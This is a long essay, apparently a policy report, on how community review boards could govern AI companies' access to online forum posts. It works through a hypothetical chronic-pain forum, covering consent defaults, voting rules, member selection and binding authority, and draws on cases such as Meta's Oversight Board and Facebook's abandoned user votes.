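| P1: people with visual impairments, Kenya | AI training and testing, research, better access to public spaces, inclusive representation, socially beneficial products; copying and sharing with credit | Remixing or modifying the photos, defamation, pornography, surveillance, uncredited use, claims to own derived works exclusively |
| P2: a group that often asks for members' consent in WhatsApp chats | Media, research, education and AI development; possibly commercial use, under conditions | Defamation, pornography, facial recognition and other surveillance, military and police uses, stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling, privacy violations, re-identification |
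| P3: people with dwarfism | Fair and appropriate inclusion in images of disability and diversity | Media, for-profit organisations, any pharmaceutical use, entertainment such as wrestling, circus acts or demeaning costumed characters |

All three banned some uses, but they disagreed about commercial use. P2 was considering it, while P3 ruled out for-profit organisations. P3 also banned pharmaceutical use. The organisation has long refused to let companies use its materials to market treatments for dwarfism, because its members do not want to be presented as needing to be "altered". An outside reviewer might well have considered medical research the most respectable use on the list. A forum for people with chronic pain, by contrast, might welcome drug research, so a board would have to ask each community.

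The study is limited evidence of what members want. One person filled in each worksheet, and P3 was anxious not to "lead my community astray". The organisations had signed paid contracts that called for them to release the finished photos openly, so they were choosing the terms for sharing, not whether to share. Three of the five researchers work at Microsoft.

The licences might also be hard to enforce in court. All three leads started from a standard Creative Commons licence that permits remixing and commercial use, but P1 banned remixing and P3 banned use by businesses. A board should write its conditions into the platform's contract with the AI company, where a lawyer can remove such contradictions. P1 and P3 also asked who would check compliance, a problem that arises after approval.

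### Can a majority decide for everyone?

A board makes one decision for thousands of people who disagree. Letting each person choose works badly in practice, although it would be simpler in principle. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that better privacy notices cannot fix a system that requires each person to understand everything relevant when signing up.

A British study of seven mental health forums, the closest real parallel to Lantern, offers figures for several ways of asking. Lobban, Caton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health*, wanted posts for research on how such forums help people. Some forums make consent to research a condition of joining, and the researchers did not accept this as valid because users had no real choice. They did the following instead:

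- One forum already let people refuse and still join. Using only posts from those who had agreed gave the researchers 53 per cent of the forum's data.
- Where there had been no free choice at sign-up, they had the hosts email users an invitation. About 4.8 per cent consented.
- On open forums, they posted a notice and offered to remove anyone's posts on request. Nobody asked.

Most people do nothing when they receive such a request, whatever it is, so whoever chooses the default largely determines the outcome. This may be why almost nobody objected on the open forums and almost nobody agreed when the email came.

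Websites show the same pattern on a far larger scale. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries for machine-readable refusals of AI training. When a web-shop platform or hosting company switched the refusal on by default, 60 to 95 per cent of its sites carried it. When site owners had to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1 per cent did. Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". Forum members may behave differently from site owners, but the owners' preferences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

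| Method | What happens if a member does nothing | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Their posts stay out | Agreement is real | Few people answer, and conversations lose most of their replies |
| Opt-out | Their posts go in | The company gets nearly whole threads | Many people never see the notice |
| Board decision alone | The board decides | Somebody has read the application properly | A member who objects has no escape |
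| Board decision with a personal right to withdraw | The board decides, but each member can leave | Combines informed review with individual choice | Withdrawal comes too late for a model the company has already trained |

The last method is the best general rule. A board's approval should not bind a member who objects. She never agreed to let these nine people decide for her, and leaving out her posts usually does little harm, though a thread with missing replies is harder to follow and a company may need whole conversations. But if so many members withdrew their posts that the data became useless, the board would have learned that it had misjudged the community.

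The right to opt out is of little use unless people can exercise it before training. The Hamburg data protection authority warns in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that a later objection works only for future training. The right also has to be easy to use. In one of the complaints collected in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a user who tried to opt out had to supply screenshots showing that a company's AI models held their personal information.

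The platform should remove objectors' posts itself before it sends any data, rather than pass on a list of people who refused, because AI developers have a poor record with such signals. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and found that developers' methods of gathering such data do not fully respect owners' refusals.

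The decision is harder when a member wants to share her posts after the board has refused. She may think that a better chatbot would help people like her, and she may be right. The 2015 White House draft law would have let a company go ahead with people who individually agreed. Whether a platform should allow this depends on why the board refused. If the reason was a risk to each writer's privacy, she can accept that risk for her own posts, provided the platform removes what she quoted from others. If the reason was harm to the group, such as bots that pass for members, her consent doesn't protect the people who would meet the bots, so the platform shouldn't supply her posts. She could still copy her own posts and send them to the company, and the board should not stop her.

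*FicSim* (2025), a small fan-fiction project, combined personal and collective choice. It collected stories to test how well software judges similarity between long works of fiction. The researchers asked each writer for permission and let writers withdraw at any time. After consulting members of fan communities, they also promised that nobody would train a model on the stories, and they require other researchers to accept the same terms. The ban on training covers the whole collection, including stories by any writers who would have allowed it.

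Asking each writer for permission is feasible for a small collection but not for Reddit. A sensible compromise is to let the default depend on how bad a mistake would be. If the company can reverse the use, or the posts are not very personal, the board could allow the use of posts unless their writers opt out. For permanent training on posts about people's health, it should require the company to use only the posts of members who opt in, even though most members will not reply.

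### Nine votes

On a board with nine seats, three each for users, moderators and platform staff, a simple majority is five votes, so no group can approve a request alone. But three staff members and two moderators could approve a request that all three user members opposed. Approval should require five votes however many members attend. Otherwise, two or three votes could be enough at a poorly attended meeting.

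The board could instead require a majority within each group, meaning at least two votes from each and six altogether. The other groups could then no longer combine to outvote users. But any two members of one group could block a request that the other seven supported, and those two might be employees, or moderators with a grudge.

The choice of rule matters even when most members agree. If each member independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a request, a simple majority would approve it 98 per cent of the time and the three-group rule only 72 per cent. These figures are rough guides, because real members talk to each other and so do not vote independently.

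Platform staff don't need a veto on the board, because the platform can decline to sign any contract it dislikes. A better rule would require five yes votes, including at least two from users and two from moderators. If each member has the same 80 per cent chance of voting yes, a request would pass about 80 per cent of the time. Two users or two moderators could still block a request, but the three staff members could not block one alone.

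This rule would let two people who opposed all AI reject every application. The board could reduce the problem by requiring them to name the finding they dispute and say what change, if any, would satisfy them. Counting votes also understates the power of well-connected members. P3's organisation settles major questions by majority vote of its board, yet P3 told Choksi and colleagues that members from long-standing families "pull extra weight". A popular moderator could similarly influence the three users.

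### The ruling on Lantern

The board should allow evaluation, allow fine-tuning only on posts whose writers agree, and refuse live retrieval.

**Evaluation: yes, with an opt-out.** Quillmere wants to test its chatbot on 20,000 posts. This is a small, reversible use, and it might catch dangerous advice before a patient follows it. The conditions would be:

- The platform notifies members by direct message as well as a public notice, waits 60 days and removes the posts of anyone who objects.
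- Quillmere runs the tests inside a secure system, takes no copy and loses access when it finishes.
- It gives Lantern's moderators the results in plain language, including any that reflect badly on the forum's own advice.

**Fine-tuning can go ahead, but only with an opt-in.** Its purpose is close to Lantern's, which is to help people live with pain. But the posts are about health, and Quillmere cannot take them out of the model later. Many of the writers have probably left the forum or died and will never see a notice, so their silence can't count as agreement.

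If 4.8 per cent of the 150,000 accounts agreed, as in the British email invitations, Quillmere would have about 7,200 contributors. If they had written as much as everyone else, it would have roughly 288,000 posts instead of six million. This might be enough for fine-tuning, though many conversations would have gaps. Quillmere could probably get more contributors by having the platform ask members when they next log in. Paying each person might also help, but someone too ill to work could find even a modest payment hard to refuse.

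Agreement from the writers would not protect the rest of the community, so the board should add these conditions:

- No insurer may use the model. Even a promise that the insurer could not read its customers' questions would not be enough. Members described their symptoms and medicines to people who shared them, and not to help a business that may have to decide on their claims.
- The chatbot must identify itself as AI, and nobody may use it to post on Lantern.
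- Part of the fee goes to a fund that Lantern's members control. Organisers in the FACTORS workshops suggested something similar, with researchers donating to causes that the community chose.
- Permission lasts two years. Quillmere then deletes the fine-tuned model or applies to renew.
- Any new use needs a new application, and so does a sale of the company. Lobban and colleagues give a good example of why: somebody who agrees to research on improving a forum has not agreed to software that diagnoses its members.

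**The decision on live retrieval is no.** Even without usernames, a web search for a quotation could lead to its writer. Lobban and colleagues paraphrase every forum post they include for this reason. The people at risk are those using Lantern now, who may stop describing a bad night honestly if their post could appear in a clinic's chatbot an hour later. The posts are already public, as Quillmere would point out, but a stranger currently has to go looking for them. The company could apply again with a version that quotes only members who have agreed to be quoted.

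The ruling has drawbacks, and the board should admit them in its published reasons. Quillmere would lose a customer and most of the posts it wanted, so it might offer the platform much less than $600,000 or abandon the deal. It might then build the chatbot from worse material, and some people in pain would get worse answers. If a poll showed that most of Lantern's members would accept the risk to their privacy in exchange for a better chatbot, the board would have good reason to reconsider the opt-in.

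## The members: who can speak for an online community

Three users, three moderators and three platform employees cast the nine votes on Lantern's request. The forum has 400,000 members, so each user on the board represents more than 130,000 people, few of whom will have heard of that user. Those people have little reason to trust the ruling if the platform picked all three users, or if all three are longtime members with the same view of the forum.

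### Who counts as the community?

According to a popular rule of thumb, 90 per cent of the people in an online community only read, 9 per cent post occasionally and 1 per cent write most of the content. Individual forums can differ a lot from this, but contributions are usually very uneven, so it matters whether one counts people or posts. If 1 per cent of Lantern's 400,000 members had written most of its archive, those 4,000 people could reasonably call it theirs, but the other members could outvote them 99 to one in an election.

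Frequent posters have the best claim to a say over the posts the company wants, because they did the work of writing them. Readers who never post contributed none of this material, but they would lose a lot if the forum died. Many can't vote because they have no account, but they could comment on the public summary of an application before the board decides.

People who have left the community, like most of those who wrote Stack Overflow's answers, are harder to hear from. The platform could email them, but few would reply. A board could instead assign one of its members to argue for them at each meeting. That member would have to guess what somebody who left in 2014 would have expected and what they might object to now, but otherwise nobody on the board has much reason to think about the people who left.

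Relatives of former members who have died should be able to withdraw posts on their behalf, though the relatives' wishes may differ from the member's, as when a family is embarrassed by a son's posts about addiction.

Posts also mention people who didn't write them, such as a member's husband or doctor. Most of these people don't know the posts exist, and they have little in common except an interest in not being identified. A seat on the board would help them less than a rule that the platform must remove names and places before it sends any data, together with a complaints address that non-members can use.

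The community that chooses the board's users therefore has to be narrower than everyone with something at stake. A workable definition is everyone who had an account before the application arrived, including people who no longer post. The cut-off date stops an AI company or its opponents from creating accounts to swing a vote.

### Users: writers and readers

Users know what it is like to use the forum without special powers, and which uses of their posts would make them stop writing. But they disagree with one another. For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people who use sites such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and interviewed 11 of them. In the interviews, people who wrote questions, answers or comments were warier of AI than people who mostly read.

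The writers worried that chatbot answers would "flatten" expertise and that they would lose the standing they had built over years. The readers liked quick summaries, and one compared AI to the arrival of the internet. A Canadian who had been on these sites for 11 years felt betrayed by the platforms' deals with AI companies: "I create content, and they sold mine."

The evidence for this contrast is thin, since it comes from only four writers and six readers. The contrast is still plausible, because readers get most of the convenience and writers lose most of the credit. One reader refused to use AI at all, although Pang and colleagues also list this person among those who welcomed AI summaries. The researchers only speculate that the same pattern holds among their survey respondents. Most of the discussion was also about chatbots and AI-written posts, and someone who enjoys a chatbot may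 still dislike the sale of a health forum's data.

Even so, a platform that filled all three user seats with its most prolific writers would probably get more refusals than its members wanted. It would also find these writers first, because they have badges and high scores. At least one seat should go to someone who mainly reads.

### Moderators: informed but not always popular

Moderators know the forum's rules, its old quarrels and its regular scams. They see the posts they remove, which other members don't, and they will have a good idea of how a bot could cause trouble. They may also want things that ordinary members don't care about, such as better moderation tools. The platform controls those tools, so a moderator has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

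There is little research on what moderators think of AI deals. Pang and colleagues interviewed only one moderator, and they warn that he cannot represent the others. He took a practical view. His subreddit's rules banned AI-generated images, but some of them impressed him, and he struggled to decide what to do. A second moderator withdrew before the interview and wrote in an email that Reddit was "my pure and unpolluted land" and that AI was contaminating it. A board could get very different advice depending on which of the two it recruited.

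The evidence on what members think of moderators is much better. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, collected 1.89 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2020 to June 2021 in which people discussed the moderators of their own subreddit. They trained a language model to sort these by attitude. About 40 per cent were negative, 9 per cent were positive and the rest were neutral.

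These percentages make moderators look worse than they are, because people seldom write a post to say that a moderator did a decent job. They are also approximate, because the model matched the human labels only 72 per cent of the time. The comparison between large and small forums is more useful. In subreddits with no more than ten posts and comments a day, the share of remarks about moderators that were positive was about six times as large as in subreddits with more than 10,000. A platform looking for experienced moderators would naturally turn to its biggest forums, where members speak least favourably of them.

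Weld and colleagues also studied what happened when a subreddit gained a new moderator. If the newcomer had already been active there and in other subreddits, and kept posting after the appointment, the share of comments about moderators that were positive rose by 2.5 percentage points. If none of this was true, it fell by half a point. These changes are small, but they suggest a simple requirement for the board, that its moderators still take part in their forums as ordinary members.

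### Staff: the people with the contract

Platform employees know what earlier licensees agreed to and what the engineers can deliver. They may also know more than any moderator about the majority of members who rarely post, because they can see what people read, when they leave and what they complain about.

The staff's employer gets the money, however, and a junior employee who votes against a deal may have to explain that vote to the manager who negotiated it. Staff may also present the company's needs as the community's. They might argue that Lantern will close without Quillmere's $600,000, which could be true, but users can't check this without seeing the accounts. The board should ask for such claims in writing, with figures.

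### Appointing members

Appointment is the quickest way to fill a seat with someone who has a particular skill. The board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, appoints five of its 12 members for their expertise.

The space game EVE Online combines election and appointment. Players elect ten members of a council that advises the developer, CCP, and CCP then appoints two more from the candidates who came 11th to 20th. CCP can use these two seats to add a missing point of view or to "find people who will echo the points they have already decided on", as the blogger wilhelm2451 (2026) points out in *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives*. The blogging site LiveJournal did the reverse, putting user-elected seats on an advisory board.

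A platform should choose the staff members who sit on a community review board, but not the users or moderators, because outsiders can rarely tell whether an appointment is balanced or just convenient for the platform.

### Electing them

Elections let members remove a representative who ignores them, but most members do not vote. The table combines figures from *Thoughts on the reduced turnout in the 2022 WMF board elections* (2022), CCP's *CSM 7* and the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which runs the fan-fiction archive AO3.

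| Election | Eligible | Voted | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia board, 2021 | 67,838 | 6,873 | 10.1% |
| Wikimedia board, 2022 | 67,574 | 5,957 | 8.8% |
| OTW board, 2024 | about 15,000 | 3,415 | 22.8% |
| OTW board, 2025 | 15,138 | 2,197 | 14.5% |
| EVE Online's seventh council | about 355,000 | 59,109 | 16.6% |

A little campaigning can change who votes, so the voters in a low-turnout election may not resemble the rest of the community. On the Catalan Wikipedia, 36 per cent of eligible members voted in 2021, when a volunteer ran a campaign. Nobody repeated the campaign in 2022, and turnout fell to 14 per cent. Turnout on the Japanese Wikipedia was under 3 per cent. In EVE's seventh election, women were about 5 per cent of players but only 3.5 per cent of voters.

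Small turnouts also help organised groups. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reported that player alliances that fight over territory had won council seats through organised voting. Ten years later, seven of the ten winners came from such alliances, according to Nosy Gamer's *Council Of Stellar Management 16 Election Results* (2021). Voters in these elections rank the candidates, and alliances can tell their members which ranking to use. Nosy Gamer's *Fun facts about CSM 16 election results* (2021) found that 34.8 per cent of the votes used one of nine rankings, most of which came from the big alliances.

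The alliances didn't cheat. They include many of the keenest players, and getting supporters to vote is a normal way to win an election. CCP has also raised interest in the council. In 2025, 55 candidates ran and 49,870 people voted, the second-highest turnout ever, according to CCP's *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025). Each account that voted received an in-game reward. But a review board has only three user seats, and on a forum where few people vote, a few hundred determined opponents of AI could win all of them, as could a few hundred employees of an AI company if their accounts were old enough.

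Platforms can also limit who may stand for election. In July 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation's board proposed that candidates have an account at least four years old, be fluent in English and have two years' recent experience in certain offices. It invited feedback on the draft. Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union*, note that ordinary members who hold no office could not run. Asking for experience is reasonable because the board's members oversee a large organisation. But on a review board, the same rule would exclude the people the user seats are for.

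Stack Overflow's moderators are elected volunteers too, but their election only gives them authority to moderate posts, not to approve the company's deals. Volunteer moderators across the Stack Exchange network went on strike in 2023 over unclear AI policies, and a year later the company still signed its contract with OpenAI.

Elections may also divide a forum. Weld and colleagues compared Reddit moderators recruited privately by existing teams with those recruited through public calls for applications, nominations or votes. After a public recruit joined, positive comments about moderators rose by 2.7 percentage points and negative comments rose by 3.0.

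### Drawing lots

A lottery is hard for organised groups to capture, and it can reach people who would never run for election. But a small board chosen by lottery can easily include no one from a minority group. Suppose that 5 per cent of Lantern's members use a wheelchair, so each random draw has a 95 per cent chance of missing them. If a lottery filled all nine seats on the board, the chance of selecting no wheelchair users would be 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63 per cent. If it fills only the three user seats, the chance is about 86 per cent. For a board of seven chosen entirely by lottery, the chance would be about 70 per cent, and for a panel of 45, about 10 per cent.

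The platform could reserve seats for particular groups, but only if it can identify their members. Forums usually don't record who is disabled, poor or writing in a second language. Many people also turn down invitations. In the British study of mental health forums, 4.8 per cent consented by email. If the same share agreed to serve, a platform would need to invite about 940 people to fill 45 places. Those who accepted would probably care more about AI than those who didn't.

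Meta, the owner of Facebook, has the most experience with something like this. Since 2022 it has run Community Forums, in which polling firms recruit a group that resembles a country's population. According to Meta, the participants read prepared materials, talk in groups of eight to ten, question experts and fill in a survey before and after. Clegg argued in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* that this produces more considered answers than an ordinary user survey, whose respondents may know little about the subject.

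The groups have been large. Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* reports that more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual worlds. More than 1,500 later discussed chatbots, and their views moved by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a panel of 503 people that Meta shared with companies including Microsoft and PayPal in November 2025.

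That month 319 Americans also discussed AI glasses, in a forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported on. Opposition to glasses in which the AI determines when to record rose from 55 per cent before the discussions to 73 per cent afterwards, while the share with no opinion fell from 13 per cent to 4 per cent. People can evidently form a view of an unfamiliar technology fairly quickly when somebody explains it to them.

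Meta's forums are a weaker guide to choosing a board. Meta says they let it learn from "the people who use our platforms", but the 319 participants matched the American population, and a national sample would contain hardly anyone from Lantern. Meta also sets the terms of the forums and uses the results only to "inform" its decisions, though it credits one forum with a role in adding an automatic mute feature to its virtual worlds.

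A panel of 45 would be too slow and expensive to judge every application, but it could meet once a year to write a forum's standing rules, which the nine-member board would apply. The lottery would then select the larger group, where a random draw is more likely to represent the community. Quillmere would also know before applying whether Lantern accepts AI training at all.

### Sending delegates

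Sub-communities can also choose people to speak for them. Wikimedia affiliates, which are local chapters and interest groups of Wikimedia volunteers, have a similar role in board elections. In 2025 the affiliates narrowed 12 eligible candidates to six, and individual members voted on those who remained (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, *The election that isn't*, 2025).

Delegates know their own group and can report back to it, but groups without an organisation get no delegate. On Reddit, the delegates would nearly always be moderators. Choosing delegates is therefore a sensible way to fill the moderator seats, with the moderators of health forums choosing one colleague and those of programming forums another, but it would do little to represent people who only read.

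### One board or thousands?

Communities on the same platform can want very different things. Weld, Zhang and Althoff asked 212 members of 627 subreddits to describe, in their own words, what they valued in their communities. They sorted the 1,481 answers into 29 categories and found that some values conflict when, for example, many newcomers arrive.

A moderator who is right about one forum can easily be wrong about another. Weld and colleagues compared subreddits whose moderators removed less than 1 per cent of posts with those that removed 2 to 3 per cent. In news forums, 39 per cent of comments about moderators were negative where moderation was stricter, against 48 per cent where it was lighter. In other forums, the stricter group had the higher share of negative comments, at 33 per cent against 26 per cent. A news forum's moderator might therefore recommend tight controls that members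 of a knitting forum would resent.

This is a good argument for giving each community its own board, but Reddit has too many communities for that to be practical. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) studied the rules of 5,225 subreddits that together held about two thirds of Reddit's activity. Giving each of them a nine-member board would take about 47,000 people, more than 15,000 of them Reddit employees. An AI company that wanted the whole archive would have to apply thousands of times.

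Changing some of the members to suit each request would be more practical. The platform would have one standing board of three staff members, one user and one moderator, who would serve for two years. When a company asked for Lantern's posts, two more users and two more moderators, all from Lantern, would join the board. Under the voting rule already proposed, Lantern's two users could block the deal together, and so could its two moderators. A lottery among Lantern members willing to serve could choose the two users, with one place reserved for somebody who mostly reads.

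For a request that covered hundreds of forums, the extra members would have to come from a few broad subject areas. They would represent each forum less precisely, and the board could still decide against a small forum with unusual wishes. Such a forum should be able to ask the board to leave it out of the request.

### Pay and conflicts of interest

Quillmere's application would take several evenings to read carefully. If nobody pays board members, the seats will go to people with spare time and strong opinions. Moderators have little spare time. The moderator Pang and colleagues interviewed said that moderators were already "stretched thin", and joked that nobody would refuse extra work "if the platform makes more money and we get a little cut".

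Members should receive a fixed fee rather than a cut of each deal, because a cut would let them earn more by approving more deals. If each of the six users and moderators spent 20 hours on Quillmere's request at $30 an hour, the fees would total $3,600, or 0.6 per cent of the $600,000 Quillmere is offering. The platform should pay this from an annual budget that it sets before it knows how the board will vote. Other moderators may resent colleagues who get paid when they do not, but without a fee, members would have to vet the contract for free.

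Some people need more than money to take part. Meta gives participants in its forums internet access, equipment and childcare when they need them. Lantern's members might need short meetings and the option to contribute in writing, since some people with chronic pain can't sit through a three-hour call.

Members should declare any job, contract or shares that connect them to the applicant, its competitors or the platform. Such connections would be common on Stack Overflow, where a respected contributor may well work for a company that wants the data. A member with one could answer questions but not vote, as on an IRB. To enforce a 12-month gap, the Wikimedia Foundation excluded from its 2025 election anyone it had paid for 20 or more hours of work a week since July 2024. A review board could use the same gap for its user and moderator seats, and also apply it after a member's term ends, so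 that nobody goes straight from approving Quillmere's request to a job there.

### Training, false names and abuse

New members would need to learn the difference between fine-tuning and live retrieval, and how to read a data contract. Whoever writes the briefing that teaches them this can influence their votes. At Stanford's forum on AI glasses, an advisory committee checked the briefing, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Lantern's board could ask both Quillmere and a critic of the deal to check its briefing for errors.

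Many members use a false name for good reason. Somebody who writes on Lantern about opioids, for example, may not want an employer to know. But board members have to sign confidentiality agreements, and nobody can check them for conflicts of interest without knowing who they are. The Wikimedia Foundation said after its 2024 vote that the winners still had to pass a background check. A review board could let one person outside the platform's management verify identities and hold the signed agreements, while everybody else, including the AI company, saw only usernames.

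Abuse is a more serious deterrent. During the 2025 Wikimedia election, a newspaper article accused one candidate of extreme political views. She and her supporters replied on a Wikimedia site that the article had distorted her words and that she had faced significant online harassment. A board member who votes to sell a support forum's posts, or to refuse money that might keep the forum open, could expect similar abuse.

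The safest course is to publish how each group voted, such as "users, two to one", without naming members. This would make elected members less accountable, because the people who elected them could not check their votes. Members who want their votes known could sign their reasons. The platform, not the forum's volunteers, should deal with threats against any member.

### Would a board only make the deals look better?

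A platform could set up a community review board just for show. It would choose agreeable members, take their advice when convenient, and announce that the community had approved the sale of its data. People who might have protested would assume that the board had already protected their interests, so a weak board could leave them worse off than no board.

Many Wikimedia volunteers worry about how the Wikimedia Foundation's board is chosen. Community members and affiliates vote on six of the 12 seats, but the vote is formally only a recommendation. In October 2025, five days before voting was due to start, the board removed two of the six shortlisted candidates. More than 200 people and 20 organisations signed petitions supporting one or both of them, and many signatories promised a boycott. Kolbe and colleagues concluded that calling the process an election was inaccurate, and the German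 chapter suggested names such as "community consultation".

The Foundation had some reason to vet candidates before the vote, since it would otherwise have had to reject a winner. But the episode shows how little a protest may achieve once a vote is under way. Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025) reported in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* that turnout was roughly keeping pace with earlier years despite the boycott, and that two of the remaining four candidates won the seats.

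A review board doesn't have to speak for everybody. Under the rules proposed for Lantern, members can keep their own posts out of a deal even if the board approves it, so nobody depends on three strangers to consent for them. The board's job is to read the application, which no ordinary member can do today and most never would, and to stop the worst requests. Nine people can do that without being a perfect sample of 400,000.

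This reply works only if the platform doesn't overstate what the board is. The platform could say that the board approved a deal, but not that the community did, and it should publish how many people were eligible to choose the members and how many took part. It also must not be able to remove a user or moderator from the board mid-term, or strike candidates off a ballot. If the members decided that they had become merely decorative after all, they could resign together and publish their reasons. The platform would then have to explain why its board was empty, an embarrassment it would not face if it had never set one up.

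## The authority: what could make a decision binding

If Lantern's whole board resigned, the platform would look bad, but Quillmere could still get the posts. A community review board has no legal power of its own, so it can stop a deal only if someone who does have that power has agreed to follow its decisions and can't easily back out.

### Who owns a forum's posts

On most platforms, members keep the copyright in what they write and give the platform a broad licence to use it. The licence is rarely exclusive, so members can publish the same words elsewhere. Reddit's and Stack Overflow's terms make the licence perpetual and irrevocable, but American law lets authors end many such licences after 35 years. Someone who answered a programming question in 2011 could try to end the licence in 2046.

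A platform's own rights over its users' posts are not entirely clear. When Reddit sued Anthropic over scraping, Anthropic replied that the suit was really a copyright complaint and that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge in California held that Reddit's rights under its user agreement are distinct from copyright and sent the case back to state court, the law firm Crowell & Moring reports. The companies argued the point again in state court that August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

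Reddit has had mixed results in its other case, against Perplexity and the search-data company SerpApi. The court dismissed its claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law displaced them. According to another law firm, Loeb & Loeb (2026), the court let Reddit seek an injunction partly because Reddit had itself written tens of thousands of posts and comments.

Community members own the copyright in their comments, though few could afford to sue over one, and the platform controls the servers and the contracts. A volunteer board has neither the copyright nor this control, so before relying on any arrangement that claims to give it power, the board should find out who has to agree to the arrangement, who can end it, and who could go to court if the platform ignored a ruling.

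### A promise from the company

Reddit's executives could announce on their own that every AI deal needs a board's approval, and they could drop the policy just as easily. A community member would have trouble suing over it, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives people about how it handles their data.

This kind of body can disappear quickly, as Google's did. On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside advisers, among them a philosopher, an economist and a former diplomat, to discuss hard questions about AI such as facial recognition. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) promised four meetings that year. One member quit within days, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Common Dreams (2019) and KQED reported that nearly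 2,500 employees then signed a petition to remove another member, the president of a conservative think tank, whose past comments they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant.

Google closed the whole council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, by adding a note to the top of the original blog post. The petitioners had asked Google to remove only one member. Google closed the council even though it could only advise and had no power to issue a binding ruling.

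In 2009 Facebook made a firmer promise, written into its terms, to let users vote on its data policies. It was responding to protests against a change that let the company keep using people's information after they left. *A Democracy called Facebook?* (Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos) describes the procedure. The company published a draft and took comments for 30 days. If more than 7,000 people commented, users had a week to vote. The result bound Facebook only if at least 30 per cent of active users took part.

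Facebook published twelve drafts and held three votes, and turnout never exceeded 0.4 per cent. In June 2012, 87 per cent of the 342,632 voters opposed the new policy, which Facebook adopted anyway. That November it proposed to abolish the voting system, and 88 per cent of the 668,872 voters opposed the changes. Facebook had just over a billion active users, so a binding result would have needed about 318 million voters. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) announced that the company would adopt the changes.

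Schrage wrote that Facebook had tried hard to tell people about the vote through emails and their news feeds. But Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the final vote and found many complaints about notice, including some from people who had found the message in a spam folder a day late. People who comment on a governance page are hardly typical users. Better notice would not have closed a gap that large, and none of the elections in the turnout table above reached 30 per cent either.

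The 30 per cent rule kept 589,141 people from setting the privacy policy for a billion. But Facebook set the threshold so high that its promise was almost worthless, and it could remove the right to vote by the same procedure. A nine-person review board avoids the turnout problem because all its members can attend. It would still need a rule that the platform can't abolish it without the board's consent.

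### A charter and a trust: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt at such a rule. Its members, about 20 experts from around the world, decide whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Under the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta must carry out these rulings unless doing so could break the law. The board's recommendations about wider policy are only advice, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*.

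Meta can't change the Oversight Board's charter alone. An amendment needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the board and a majority of the trustees who manage the board's money. The trustees can remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they ruled. However, Meta appoints the trustees, and the charter gives users no right to take Meta to court if it ignores the board.

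Funding is the weak point, because an irrevocable trust protects the money a company has already paid but doesn't oblige it to pay more. Meta gave the Oversight Board's trust $130 million in 2019 and later committed another $150 million, and the board says Meta can't take these contributions back. Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would keep the board running through 2028. But in April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the funding significantly, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases.

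Meta has always complied with the board's binding rulings, according to Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the board. He gave an example in the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents. Meta had taken a different view of the video, and the board feared that Hun Sen might block Facebook in revenge, but Meta took it down. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, which Meta was free to decline and did.

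The record on advice is harder to judge. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that, by the board's own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75 per cent of its recommendations in whole or in part. The Oversight Board (2026) reports 74 per cent for "implementation or progress", which is a looser standard, though the board requires proof from Meta before it counts a change as implemented. But in these percentages a reworded notice counts as much as an expensive new policy, and a board that wanted a high score could recommend easy changes.

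Yoshino thinks the recommendations have had more effect than the rulings, many of which corrected obvious mistakes. This is decent evidence that an advisory body can change a company, but it may not apply to data deals. Taking down one video usually costs Meta very little, and a recommendation lets it choose a cheap way to comply. A board that rejected Reddit's contract with Google would have cost Reddit $60 million a year.

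### Would other companies copy it?

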